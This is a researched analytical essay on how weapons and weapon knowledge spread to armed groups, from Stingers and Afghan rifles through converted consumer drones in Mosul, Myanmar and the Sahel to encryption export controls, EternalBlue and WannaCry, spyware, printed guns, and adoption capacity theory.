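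The market for such missiles was also small. According to the 2004 study, an anti-aircraft missile is of little use for crime, coercion or personal protection. Hardly anyone needs to shoot down an aircraft, whereas a villager can use a Kalashnikov every day. A Stinger is portable, easy to hide and effective, but it is also expensive, specialised and hard to use well, so it lacks several of the other traits Cronin lists.

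Several governments have since agreed in principle to build launch controls into new missiles so that only authorised users can fire them. By 2015 no model seemed to have a secure launch control. Designers would have to keep the missile ready to fire within seconds, stop thieves from bypassing the control, and set up a system for issuing and renewing codes. Under the agreements, the controls also should not make the missile less effective for its lawful user, which gives an army an easy reason to leave them out.

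### A larger arsenal changes hands

The United States later armed an Afghan government, and lost control of far more weapons when that government fell in August 2021. *Open Markets* (Blancafort, LeBrun and Varisco, 2025) cites a US Defense Department estimate that about 316,000 of the 427,000 small arms and light weapons it had sent since 2005 were still in the country. The Taliban captured most of the weapons the army had left.

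Researchers who checked Afghan markets in late 2022 heard that Kalashnikov prices had at first dropped from $745 to $220. But Afghan weapons did not spread abroad on the scale that Libyan weapons did after 2011. Blancafort and colleagues describe a "slow drip" into Pakistan, probably with the tacit approval of at least some local Taliban officials, and think that supplies to allied militants are significant.

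The Taliban had their own reasons to limit the trade. As insurgents they had bought guns from smugglers, but now they ran a state and saw other people's guns as a threat. They introduced permits, searched houses and banned smuggling. In November 2024 their leader gave himself sole power to authorise the distribution of weapons, partly to weaken a rival faction. Many local commanders still regard the guns they fought with as their own and resist registering them.

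### Does the weapon explain the violence?

Hammes's review is largely favourable, and he recommends the book to anyone who works on national security. His one real reservation is that restricting dynamite treats a symptom if American bombings went on until the country dealt with the bombers' social grievances. He adds that treating symptoms can itself do harm, and blames two decades of counter-terrorism for the heavily militarised police at American protests in 2020.

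A broader objection to Cronin's theory is that access can't explain who becomes a bomber, since millions of miners and builders had access to dynamite and very few of them bombed anyone. Americans also kept making dynamite after the anarchist campaign died out. Grievance and organisation seem to explain more. An armed group needs leaders who can hold it together and a cause that attracts recruits, and suicide attacks depend far more on these than on any new technology.

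Killicoat found that cheaper rifles went with a higher risk of civil war, even after he allowed for other known causes and tried to rule out that war itself had made the rifles cheap. The effect was small. A 10 per cent rise in the world price would reduce the risk by about 0.5 per cent. He could not show that motives affected the price, but he used crude stand-ins for motive, such as murder rates and the share of young men in the population.

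New weapons probably affect what violent people do more than how many people turn to violence. A group with a grievance in 1850 could riot or stab an official, and by 1885 it could also blow up a railway station. Cronin's theory best explains this kind of change, and small drones are one of her modern examples. It is less good at explaining how much terrorism there is, and she writes that most attacks still rely on familiar weapons such as guns and bombs, or on vehicles and knives.

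## How did small drones reach armed groups?

Armed groups got most of their small drones by buying aircraft made for photographers, hobbyists and farmers and turning them into weapons. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by ACLED, which counts violent events worldwide, records 469 non-state groups that had used drones in an attack at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, by the Danish research institute DIIS, puts the number of groups known to possess drones at just over 65. Much of the difference may be because ACLED includes gangs and small militias, and Myanmar alone has hundreds of armed groups.

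### Phones, farms and ordinary shops

A small drone needs a camera, a satellite-positioning receiver, motion sensors and a light battery. Phone makers had made all of these cheap by the early 2010s, and hobbyists worked out how to combine them. An on-board computer corrects the drone's balance many times a second, so a beginner can let go of the controls and the drone will hover. Drone makers had built much of the pilot's skill into the product, as the makers of DNA-copying machines did with the skill of lab workers.

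Premium Times' *Sahel militants turn civilian drones into deadly weapons* reports that ordinary West African shops sell drones for farming, filming events and communication, and that smugglers can easily hide them. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) notes that people in Myanmar already had experience with Chinese agricultural drones before the war there. Customs officers can't recognize drones as weapons as easily as rifles, because a crate of quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) could be for a wedding photographer or a rebel.

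Converted drones are limited weapons. Most quadcopters fly for less than an hour and carry very little, though agricultural drones can lift mortar rounds. Armed groups have generally used converted drones against nearby trenches, checkpoints and vehicles.

### The Islamic State over Mosul

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held large parts of Iraq and Syria, pioneered this use of consumer drones. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) dates the group's first drone kill to October 2016, when explosives hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. In January 2017 the group released a video of quadcopters dropping small bombs. By that spring, while Iraqi forces were fighting to retake Mosul, the group was carrying out 60 to more than 100 such attacks a month.

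General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said that 70 Islamic State drones appeared within 24 hours in early 2017 and the Iraqi offensive nearly stopped. American aircraft controlled the sky above the drones, but the only available response was small-arms fire. The drones did not kill large numbers of people, but they frightened soldiers and civilians, and Islamic State also used them to direct suicide drivers through the streets and to correct mortar fire.

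The group bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers set up firms in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain to move money and equipment to it. Investigators traced nine recovered quadcopters to different sellers, so there were probably several supply networks. A central bureaucracy organised the conversion work, and Rassler thinks the group had been planning the campaign for at least a year. Few armed groups could have converted and flown so many quadcopters, even though anyone could buy one.

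The coalition tried to impose a no-fly zone for commercial drones over all of Mosul. The Islamic State reportedly found ways around it, though Rassler is not sure these workarounds succeeded. In September 2017 there were only seven reported sightings of the group's drones, but it had lost Mosul by then, so the drop is weak evidence of whether the no-fly zone helped.

### Myanmar's rebels build an air force

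Myanmar is the best-documented case of an outsider gaining an advantage with drones and then losing it. After the army overthrew the elected government in February 2021 and killed hundreds of protesters, many young people took up arms against it with very few guns and little ammunition. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) dates their first reported use of drones to December 2021. By mid-2025, ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups in over 600 places. The true number of strikes is higher, because ACLED counts all the strikes on one place in one day as a single event and codes strikes during active fighting as battles.

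The rebels learned from online videos, downloaded manuals and each other. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) lists decentralised networks for sharing knowledge among the reasons drones spread so fast. An ACLED analyst quoted in DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* says that skill with drones also helped the new groups win the respect and cooperation of the older, better-armed ethnic armies on the borders.

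In late 2023 three of those ethnic armies launched an offensive called Operation 1027 in the north-east. They had spent months buying drones from Chinese commercial outlets, and newer groups experienced in drone attacks joined them. Arnold writes that the attackers probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs on army positions, many of them hilltop forts that insurgents had never had the artillery to break. By the end of 2024, resistance groups held more than 40 per cent of the country.

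Drones were only part of the reason the ethnic armies advanced. These armies had decades of fighting experience, they captured heavy weapons along the way, and their enemy was exhausted. But earlier insurgents had also been experienced, and they could not bomb a fortified town from the air.

Myanmar's army was slow to see what cheap commercial drones could do. It already had jets and no rival in the air, so it gained less from a small drone than a rebel did. Trained archers had likewise gained less from handguns than peasants had. The army also bought its equipment through a central system that Arnold calls stagnant. That system had supplied a few military-grade Chinese drones, mainly for reconnaissance.

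### From Ukraine to the Sahel

In Ukraine, the first outsiders to take up drones were civilian volunteers helping the army. They began flying drones for Ukrainian units in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, and bought many of them with donations while official purchasing lagged. The army later took up drones itself, and since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have deployed them by the millions. *On the Horizon*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that the war's innovations keep lowering the barriers for other groups.

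The Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, offers some support for this. A Reuters story in Daily Sabah, *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026), connects the two wars in its title. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) studied 245 strikes by four armed groups there and around Lake Chad. In 2023 these groups were dropping improvised bombs from quadcopters. By mid-2026 they also had first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into a target using the drone's camera. Some carried armour-piercing warheads, and some were controlled through an optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot block. One attack used 25 drones at once.

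Two of the four groups are JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist movement in northern Mali. La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026) cites ACLED data showing that JNIM made fewer than ten armed drone strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025. ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks in all of Africa in 2025, so the two sources must be counting different things, but both report a steep rise.

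Foreign instructors seem to have brought some of the skill. According to a CNN report relayed by La Nouvelle Tribune, about fifteen Ukrainian drone specialists have been working with the FLA, training fighters and helping to run operations. One of them says he helped the FLA capture the city of Kidal in April 2026. Ukraine denied any involvement when Mali and Niger accused it in 2024. No source directly connects JNIM with Ukrainian training, but JNIM and the FLA coordinated their attacks at Kidal. Former FLA members had also joined JNIM by 2025, according to AGI's *Come i droni stanno cambiando la guerra in Sahel* (2025). JNIM could therefore have learned from the FLA without foreign instructors of its own.

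### Colombia and Mexico

In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry's figures for the same years are 0, 61 and 333. The counts differ, but both rose several-fold between 2024 and 2025.

Attacks have kept increasing, but more slowly. *Colombia es el país con más ataques con drones en América Latina* (Díaz, 2026) reports 418 attacks so far in 2026, more than half of them in the department of Cauca. The article calls this a rise of 125 per cent on the 333 attacks of 2025, but the rise is about 25 per cent, with part of the year still to come. Most of the drones come from China through commercial platforms. Buyers with clean records, front men, informal traders and smugglers then pass them to the armed groups, mainly ELN guerrillas and factions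 that rejected the FARC's peace deal.

The Mexican figures are much less reliable. Solace Global's *Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025* (2025), a consultancy's report, describes a unit of drone operators in the Jalisco New Generation Cartel that watches and attacks rival gangs in the states of Michoacán and Jalisco. It also repeats a claim from Mexican media that the authorities dismantle up to eight explosive drones a day in Michoacán. Eight a day would come to nearly 3,000 a year, so the figure probably describes the worst days.

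### Has any group used AI guidance?

Nobody seems to have documented an attack in which a non-state group's drone used AI to find or follow its target. The closest claim is about JNIM. Milnes and Lyammouri (2025) write that commercial drones modified with consumer tools and "offline artificial intelligence" are now enough for increasingly lethal operations. According to AGI's account of their paper, JNIM uses such software to plan flight paths and avoid jamming.

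This general claim about capability would need a recovered drone or a described attack to support it. In 2026, the same two researchers listed the region's most advanced drone capabilities, including fibre-optic control and the 25-drone attack, but not AI guidance. The attack did not require AI guidance, since 25 pilots can fly 25 drones at once. Reports of militants using AI in Nigeria concern battlefield planning and explosives, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«داعش» في نيجيريا طوّر برنامجاً تكنولوجياً متقدماً*.

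### Long-range drones from a patron

The drones that Yemen's Houthi movement has fired at Saudi Arabia, Israel and ships in the Red Sea are a different kind of weapon. They can fly hundreds of kilometres or more, and they are not sold in shops. Iran has given the Houthis designs, parts and training, though it denies arming them. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* reports that drones built to crash into their targets are becoming more like short-range missiles as their guidance, engines and warheads improve.

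Patrons were supplying large drones well before this. *Reaping the Whirlwind* (Plaw and Santoro, 2017), an article on drones flown by non-state groups, describes a June 2017 attack with a Shahed-129, an Iranian military drone, on a US-led force near al-Tanf, on the Syrian-Iraqi border.

Both sides in Sudan's war rely on foreign states for drones. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) cites ACLED's finding that Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt supply the army's drone technology, while networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army. Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025. Drone attacks rose by 81 per cent in a year and deaths from them by 600 per cent, so the average attack killed far more people.

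A group that depends on a patron can strike targets much farther away than one that converts quadcopters, but it can lose its supply if the patron changes its mind or an enemy intercepts the shipments. The patron's technology can also spread to groups it didn't intend to arm. ADF Magazine reports that the Houthis, whom Iran supplied, are now working with al-Shabaab and the Islamic State's branch in Somalia to develop drones.

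Long-range drones may account for much of the world total of drone attacks by non-state groups. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90 per cent of these attacks take place in the Middle East and North Africa. This is hard to reconcile with ACLED's count of more than 2,100 strike events in Myanmar. If those were less than a tenth of the total, the total would exceed 21,000, so the paper may use a different period or definition from ACLED's.

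### Import rules and export controls

Governments that tried to stop armed groups from buying consumer drones have mostly failed. Nigeria strictly controls imports of civilian drones, but in January 2026 jihadists attacked an army base in Borno state with several armed drones. A researcher quoted by La Nouvelle Tribune says the jihadists get drones through smuggling networks. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the supply lines of the Islamic State's West African branch run through Lagos, Kano and Dubai, and are hard for the government to target because they overlap with legitimate businesses.

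China's restrictions had more effect because China makes most consumer drones and shares a long border with Myanmar. That made it close to a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, supplier or skill that every route to a weapon must pass through. In September 2024, Myanmar's army asked China to block drones and parts on their way to the resistance, and Arnold dates the start of the clampdown to November. An expert told ACLED that the price of an agricultural drone had risen from about $3,000 in 2023 to around $6,250. Inflation and the fall of Myanmar's currency caused part of the increase, but Chinese border closures also forced smugglers onto longer and more expensive routes.

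The colonial powers could rarely agree to stop selling guns to Africa. China could limit drone sales without anyone's agreement, but it acted only when it feared that Myanmar's army might collapse and Chinese investments might be lost. Colombian armed groups were still getting Chinese drones two years later.

### Myanmar's army catches up

Operation 1027 persuaded the army it had been wrong about cheap drones. In mid-2024 the army bought 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China and refitted them. That July it set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare, about two and a half years after the first reported rebel drone attack. China and Russia helped with training and equipment. The army also copied its enemies. ACLED describes an army drone with the same design as ones the resistance had long made, though both sides may have taken some ideas from the same foreign source.

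The army also put jammers, which cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, in almost all its major bases. Some had a range of up to a kilometre. One small group in Sagaing region went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jammers. Better-funded groups could still get through, but none of them adopted the fibre-optic drones that were already changing the war in Ukraine. Jamming did not always save a base. At Falam, in the west, the besieged troops kept their jammers on, but the attackers took the base with small arms.

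Arnold judges that the army had the initiative in drone warfare by mid-2025, and a later count supports him. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) attributes 40 drone strike events to the army and 12 to the People's Defence Forces, the armed groups formed after the coup, as of 25 February 2026. By mid-2025 the army's drones had killed at least 191 people, at least 158 of them civilians.

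Drones' contribution to the army's recovery on the ground is less clear. The army had also deployed more than 70,000 conscripts, received more Chinese aid and benefited from a ceasefire signed by one of the three ethnic armies. By August 2025 the army had retaken some important towns and roads, but the resistance still held most of the towns it had captured in 2024, along with large rural areas.

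### The Gillis' objection

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli expected that drones would not redistribute power in the international system. Their paper *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2016) argues that the aircraft is the easy part. Serious military operations with drones also require a complex and expensive supporting system and people experienced in coordinating many advanced machines, and the paper argues that many countries lack both. The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) gives another of their reasons, that simple countermeasures such as rifle fire and off-the-shelf software could defeat the drones of the time. The Gillis and three co-authors restated the sceptical case in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022).

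The Gillis' first argument still holds for the advanced drones they mainly had in mind. The Houthis and the Rapid Support Forces got long-range drones because states with industries backed them. The argument applies less well to converted quadcopters, because a rebel who wants to bomb a checkpoint two kilometres away does not need satellite links or an air base. Armed groups left out most of the system the Gillis described and accepted a weaker weapon. This was enough to help Myanmar's rebels take territory from a much larger army, although it shifted power within one country, and the Gillis were writing about power between states.

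Rifle fire worked poorly against drones at Mosul. Jammers worked well in Myanmar, but they do not work against the fibre-optic drones now used in the Sahel.

Events in Myanmar after 2024 support the Gillis' argument better than earlier events there. Once both sides wanted cheap drones in large numbers, the side supported by foreign factories, instructors and jammers gained the advantage. This has not happened in the Sahel so far. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have bought armed drones from Turkey and announced a joint force of 5,000 soldiers, but on 28 September 2026 JNIM opened an ambush on a Malian and Russian convoy near Niono with drone strikes. Local sources said at least four Russians died.

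## What happens when the weapon is information that can be copied?

Drones have to be physically delivered to their users, so China could make them more expensive in Myanmar by closing border crossings. A computer program can reach anyone with an internet connection, and copying it costs almost nothing. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

Nobody can reverse the release of a file. When the CIA bought back a Stinger missile, there was one fewer for sale, but someone who buys back a stolen file gets only one copy and can't find out how many others exist.

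People copied knowledge of weapons long before computers, but the scholars who passed gunpowder recipes around Europe still needed craftsmen to make gun barrels. A machine carries out a program's instructions, so using a program takes far less skill than writing it.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades the United States classed it as a munition and required a licence to export it. Officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence.

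Few outsiders could use good encryption before the late 1970s because the sender and recipient had to share a secret key, which governments delivered by courier. Academics then developed public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on such research, but a committee recommended only that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers.

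In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) write that officials soon realised they could still control deployment through export licences. Both are well informed but not neutral, since Diffie helped invent public-key cryptography and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules.

In June 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. The Senate was considering a resolution in favour of making manufacturers build in "trap doors" for the government. In a sworn statement, the *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, he says he wanted Americans to have strong encryption before it became illegal. PGP spread around the world, and Amnesty International used it to protect its people overseas.

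The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of breaking the arms export rules. He said other people had put PGP on the internet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted*. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it could not have recalled the copies of PGP already in circulation.

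### Printed code and the Bernstein case

The export rules treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write, as a $55 book. A computer could scan the typeface, so a buyer abroad could turn the book back into a working program. The publisher had asked the State Department to confirm that the book was exempt but got no answer. When the engineer Phil Karn asked to export a floppy disk with code from another book, the government ruled that the disk was a defence article, although it had allowed that book to be exported.

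Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it along with a paper on the method. The State Department told him he would need a licence for the program, the paper and instructions he had written in English. After he sued, it dropped the requirement for the paper. Under later rules, "exporting" a program included putting it on a website that foreigners could reach.

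In May 1999, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). It held that source code can express ideas and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the ruling for a rehearing, the government changed its rules, and the case went back to the lower court in April 2000. The suit put pressure on the government but did not settle whether the controls were legal.

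### Why the controls failed, and what they delayed

Foreign companies were selling encryption too. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption, and the foreign products were on average comparable in quality to American ones. A lobby group, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the survey. The number of products is also weak evidence of how many people used them, and an earlier government study had found that some foreign products were less secure than labeled.

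The U.S. Department of Commerce argued that controls on encryption could still work, because most suppliers were in friendly countries that shared American concerns. This looked plausible in 1998, when the United States persuaded 32 other countries to exempt only the weaker mass-market products from a common control list. Then Europeans learned more about Echelon, an American-led system for intercepting commercial communications, and many concluded that its purpose was to spy on their companies. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it was ending export controls on encryption among its members and close trading partners. As with guns in colonial Africa, the supplier countries did not trust one another enough to restrict the trade together.

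Demand had also changed, because banks and online shops now needed encryption. American software companies were losing customers. The German company Brokat won half of the European internet banking market after it began offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. The US government was also a large customer, and wanted to buy commercial software that was secure enough for its own use. In January 2000 it lifted most controls on retail encryption products once each product had been reviewed, and let people post freely available source code online if they notified the authorities.

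The controls had nevertheless delayed the ordinary use of strong encryption, even inside the United States, where it was always legal. American computer companies typically made more than half of their sales abroad, and a second, stronger version of their products for the home market would have been expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* reports that the administration therefore used export rules to influence what Americans could buy.

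From 1992, companies could easily export products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years to try every 56-bit key. By the late 1990s, customers wanted 128 bits.

A determined activist could therefore get strong encryption from 1991, but people who used whatever came with their software often had to wait until about 2000. Diffie and Landau say the policy worked for forty of its fifty years. This seems generous, since by their own account hardly anyone but governments and armies wanted encryption for much of that time. They also blame cost and technical difficulty for the slow adoption of encryption.

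### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA had software for breaking into computers, including EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software) for Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue and other NSA tools, and on 7 January 2017 it announced an auction of dozens of them. Roberts (2017), in *Microsoft Says It Has Patched Leaked NSA Hacks*, reports that the group was widely believed to be a front for the Russian government.

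The NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, according to unnamed sources quoted by the Washington Post and cited in Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. On 14 March, Microsoft issued a patch, a small update that removes the flaw. On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers published the tools for anyone to download. Microsoft replied that it had already fixed most of the flaws, and Roberts concluded the next day that the worst fears had not come true.

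On 12 May, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the publication, WannaCry began spreading from computer to computer. It locked people's files and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) confirmed that the attackers had used the stolen NSA exploits, and that many computers still lacked the patch. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official British inquiry.

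The inquiry shows how England's National Health Service failed to install a patch it had been told about. NHS Digital, its technology agency, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April but could not make hospitals act on them, and the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. About 5 per cent of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, which had no patch until after the attack. Some of that equipment was inside scanners that only the manufacturer could update.

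The WannaCry attack affected at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, including 34 whose computers it infected, and led to an estimated 19,494 cancelled appointments. It might have been worse, but a security researcher activated a kill switch that evening that stopped WannaCry from locking more machines. Two days later, only 44 per cent of family doctors' practices had applied the necessary patches.

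Secrecy probably lengthened the delay in patching. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) reported that Microsoft had credited nobody with finding the flaw. A busy hospital technician had little reason to guess that thieves already had an NSA weapon that used it. A stronger warning might have helped other attackers find the flaw before people installed the patch, but the Shadow Brokers already had the exploit and could publish it at any time.

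The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* blames WannaCry on a North Korean team that it also holds responsible for attacking Sony Pictures and stealing from Bangladesh's central bank. The leak gave a poor state an exploit that the NSA had developed. But North Korea's hackers were already skilled and organised, so WannaCry is weak evidence of what a lone beginner could have done with the same files.

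Unlike a rifle, an exploit also loses value as people install the patch for it, because it no longer works on their computers. The harm from a release can therefore shrink even though the leaked copies still exist, but only as fast as people update their machines.

### Commercial spyware

Many governments can't find flaws like the one behind EternalBlue, but they and their police forces can buy spyware from a company that does. The best-known supplier is NSO Group, founded in Israel, whose Pegasus spyware can take over a phone, read its messages and switch on its microphone. Because Pegasus runs on the phone itself, it can read messages that are encrypted in transit.

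Spyware's buyers are mostly governments, so it has given weaker states an ability that only a few strong ones used to have. It has helped people outside the state much less, and journalists and dissidents have often been its targets.

Suppliers have good reason not to let customers copy their exploits. A customer with a copy might resell it, and wider use would make Apple or Google more likely to find and fix the flaw. Companies such as NSO therefore sell a service that depends on their continued support, which gives governments a company to regulate. Israel required licences for NSO's exports, and the United States put the company on a trade blacklist in 2021. But other companies sell similar tools, so a buyer turned away by one supplier may find another.

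### Printed firearms

In 2013 an American group called Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. The State Department told the group to take them down, citing the same arms export rules it had used against Bernstein. People had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies stayed online.

Far fewer people seem to have made printed guns than have downloaded the files. A printer replaces some of a gunsmith's skill, but the user still has to get ammunition and suitable materials, put the parts together and judge whether the gun is safe to fire. Printed guns therefore appeal mainly to people who can't easily get ordinary ones, and there is little reason to print one where better guns, such as used Kalashnikovs, are cheap.

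The best evidence that printed guns can matter in a war comes from Myanmar. Some resistance groups there printed guns from designs they found online, which helped arm people who would otherwise have had no weapons. But ammunition remained scarce, fighters generally preferred factory-made rifles once they could capture or buy them, and the groups' drones changed the war far more than their printed guns did.

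### What stays scarce after release

Once a weapon's code or design is public, its holder loses control of the written knowledge and any skill the makers built into the file. How much this helps outsiders depends on what else the weapon needs. The encryption program PGP needed only an ordinary computer, so the government had nothing else it could restrict to keep people from using it. An open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is just as easy to copy but may need much more expensive hardware to run.

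After the information behind a weapon is released, governments can still act on the other things needed to use it, such as ammunition, suitable materials and practised people, which are no easier to copy than before. An exploit needs unpatched computers, and owners can patch theirs. Spyware needs a supplier who keeps finding new flaws. To limit printed guns, governments would probably do better to watch ammunition sales than to try to remove the files from one website after another.

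## Why do groups that obtain a weapon often fail to use it well?

Several navies have owned aircraft carriers since 1945, but very few have learned to fight with them as the United States does. A carrier needs escorts, trained aircrews and officers who know how to use them together. According to Chavez's review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* of Michael Horowitz's book, most countries have preferred to threaten others' carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. The carrier is one of Horowitz's main cases for adoption capacity theory, which tries to explain who can take up a new way of fighting.

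### Money and organisational change

According to the theory, an army or armed group can adopt an innovation only if it can pay for it and change its organisation to use it. The expense depends mainly on the cost of each unit, and is lower when the technology also has civilian uses. The organisation needs new doctrine, training and recruitment. The theory doesn't explain who wants the innovation.

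An organisation's ability to change is harder to measure than its money. Horowitz judges it by how broadly the organisation defines its task, how much it experiments, and how old it is. The US Army in Vietnam, for example, defined its task narrowly. It relied on overwhelming firepower and measured success by body counts, which made it harder to adopt counter-insurgency methods.

The two demands give four combinations. *Emerging Technology + International Security* (Lin-Greenberg, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, arranges them as follows.

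| | Little money needed | A lot of money needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Little organisational change** | Chemical warfare: spreads fast, with a small and brief advantage for the first user | Nuclear weapons: spread at a medium pace and tend to favour existing powers |
| **A lot of organisational change** | Suicide attacks and blitzkrieg: spread at a medium pace and threaten existing powers | Carrier warfare: spreads slowly and gives the first user a long advantage |

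Horowitz's fourth main case, the battle fleets of the early twentieth century, falls in the middle on both counts, according to the Yale Review of International Studies. Britain's *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany could pay for the new ships and had fewer old ships to replace, so after a slow start it gained on Britain.

The theory's main prediction follows from the two demands. If an innovation is expensive, only rich states can buy it, so the gap between them and everyone else grows. If it is cheap but requires a different way of working, wealth helps much less, and a new force has an advantage because it has little to unlearn. In CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), Horowitz says that established routines can become an "albatross", and cites Germany's defeat of France in 1940 as an example of what can follow.

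Horowitz's account is weakest in how it measures organisational capacity. The Yale Review of International Studies argues that he never quite defines the term, which makes it tempting to conclude that a state had the capacity because it succeeded. The review also questions whether age makes an organisation rigid, since an old organisation may have survived because it adapted well.

### A test on 233 terrorist groups

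Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) tests the theory statistically on terrorist groups, because there have been hundreds of them and some adopted suicide attacks while most did not. The equipment is cheap (the paper repeats a common estimate of $150 for a bomb), but the organisational demands are much greater. Groups that had traditionally trained members to avoid capture and withstand interrogation now had to recruit and prepare people who would die in the attack. They also lost whatever those people had learned. Hamas began by sending trained members and later recruited outsiders for single attacks, which spared its experienced members.

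His data came from a RAND database of 823 groups active between 1968 and 2006. He kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person, because many of the others might have existed only on paper. Forty-one of the 233 had used suicide attacks. He measured each group's age in years from its founding to 2006, so Hamas, founded in 1988, was 18 and the Provisional IRA, founded in 1969, was 37.

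Older groups were less likely to have adopted suicide attacks, even after controlling for their motives, region and any ties to al-Qaeda. In the fullest model, though, this held only for groups with religious aims. A religious group in its first five years had a 50 to 60 per cent chance of adopting them, which fell to 27 per cent by year 15 and 15 per cent by year 22. For other groups the chance never rose above 7.5 per cent, and age made no clear difference. Nationalist groups were no more likely to adopt than others, which counts against the political scientist Robert Pape's argument that foreign occupation drives suicide attacks.

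Horowitz thinks religion mattered mainly because religious groups knew and trained one another. He can't separate the effect of these ties from that of the groups' beliefs, since 69 of the 75 religious groups were Islamic and none of the other six adopted suicide attacks. But he points out that about a quarter of adopters were not religious. They include the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, who carried out 191 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003, more than any other group.

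### How al-Qaeda learned from Hezbollah

Nearly every group that adopted suicide attacks had some link to a group that had already used them. Most of these links lead back to Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement that began its campaign in 1982, or to al-Qaeda. Some groups only read about what others had done, but many met and trained together. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians, most of them members of Hamas, to Lebanon, where they apparently trained with Hezbollah.

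Al-Qaeda's case is the most revealing because it already had money, weapons and committed members. Until the mid-1990s it had mostly financed and trained other people's fighters. When Osama bin Laden decided it should carry out a large attack itself, he sent senior commanders and members of its Kenya cell to learn from Hezbollah. He reportedly told them to study the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut. They came back with what they needed for the 1998 attacks on the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Horowitz takes this account from the 9/11 Commission's report, which drew on intelligence briefings and court testimony.

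Bin Laden considered Hezbollah the experts on suicide attacks, even though it was Shia, al-Qaeda was Sunni, and Hezbollah had not carried out such an attack for years. He wanted his men to talk to people who had planned one, evidently because he did not think press coverage of the Beirut bombing was enough. The physicist Merle Tuve similarly hired someone who had already worked on a cyclotron.

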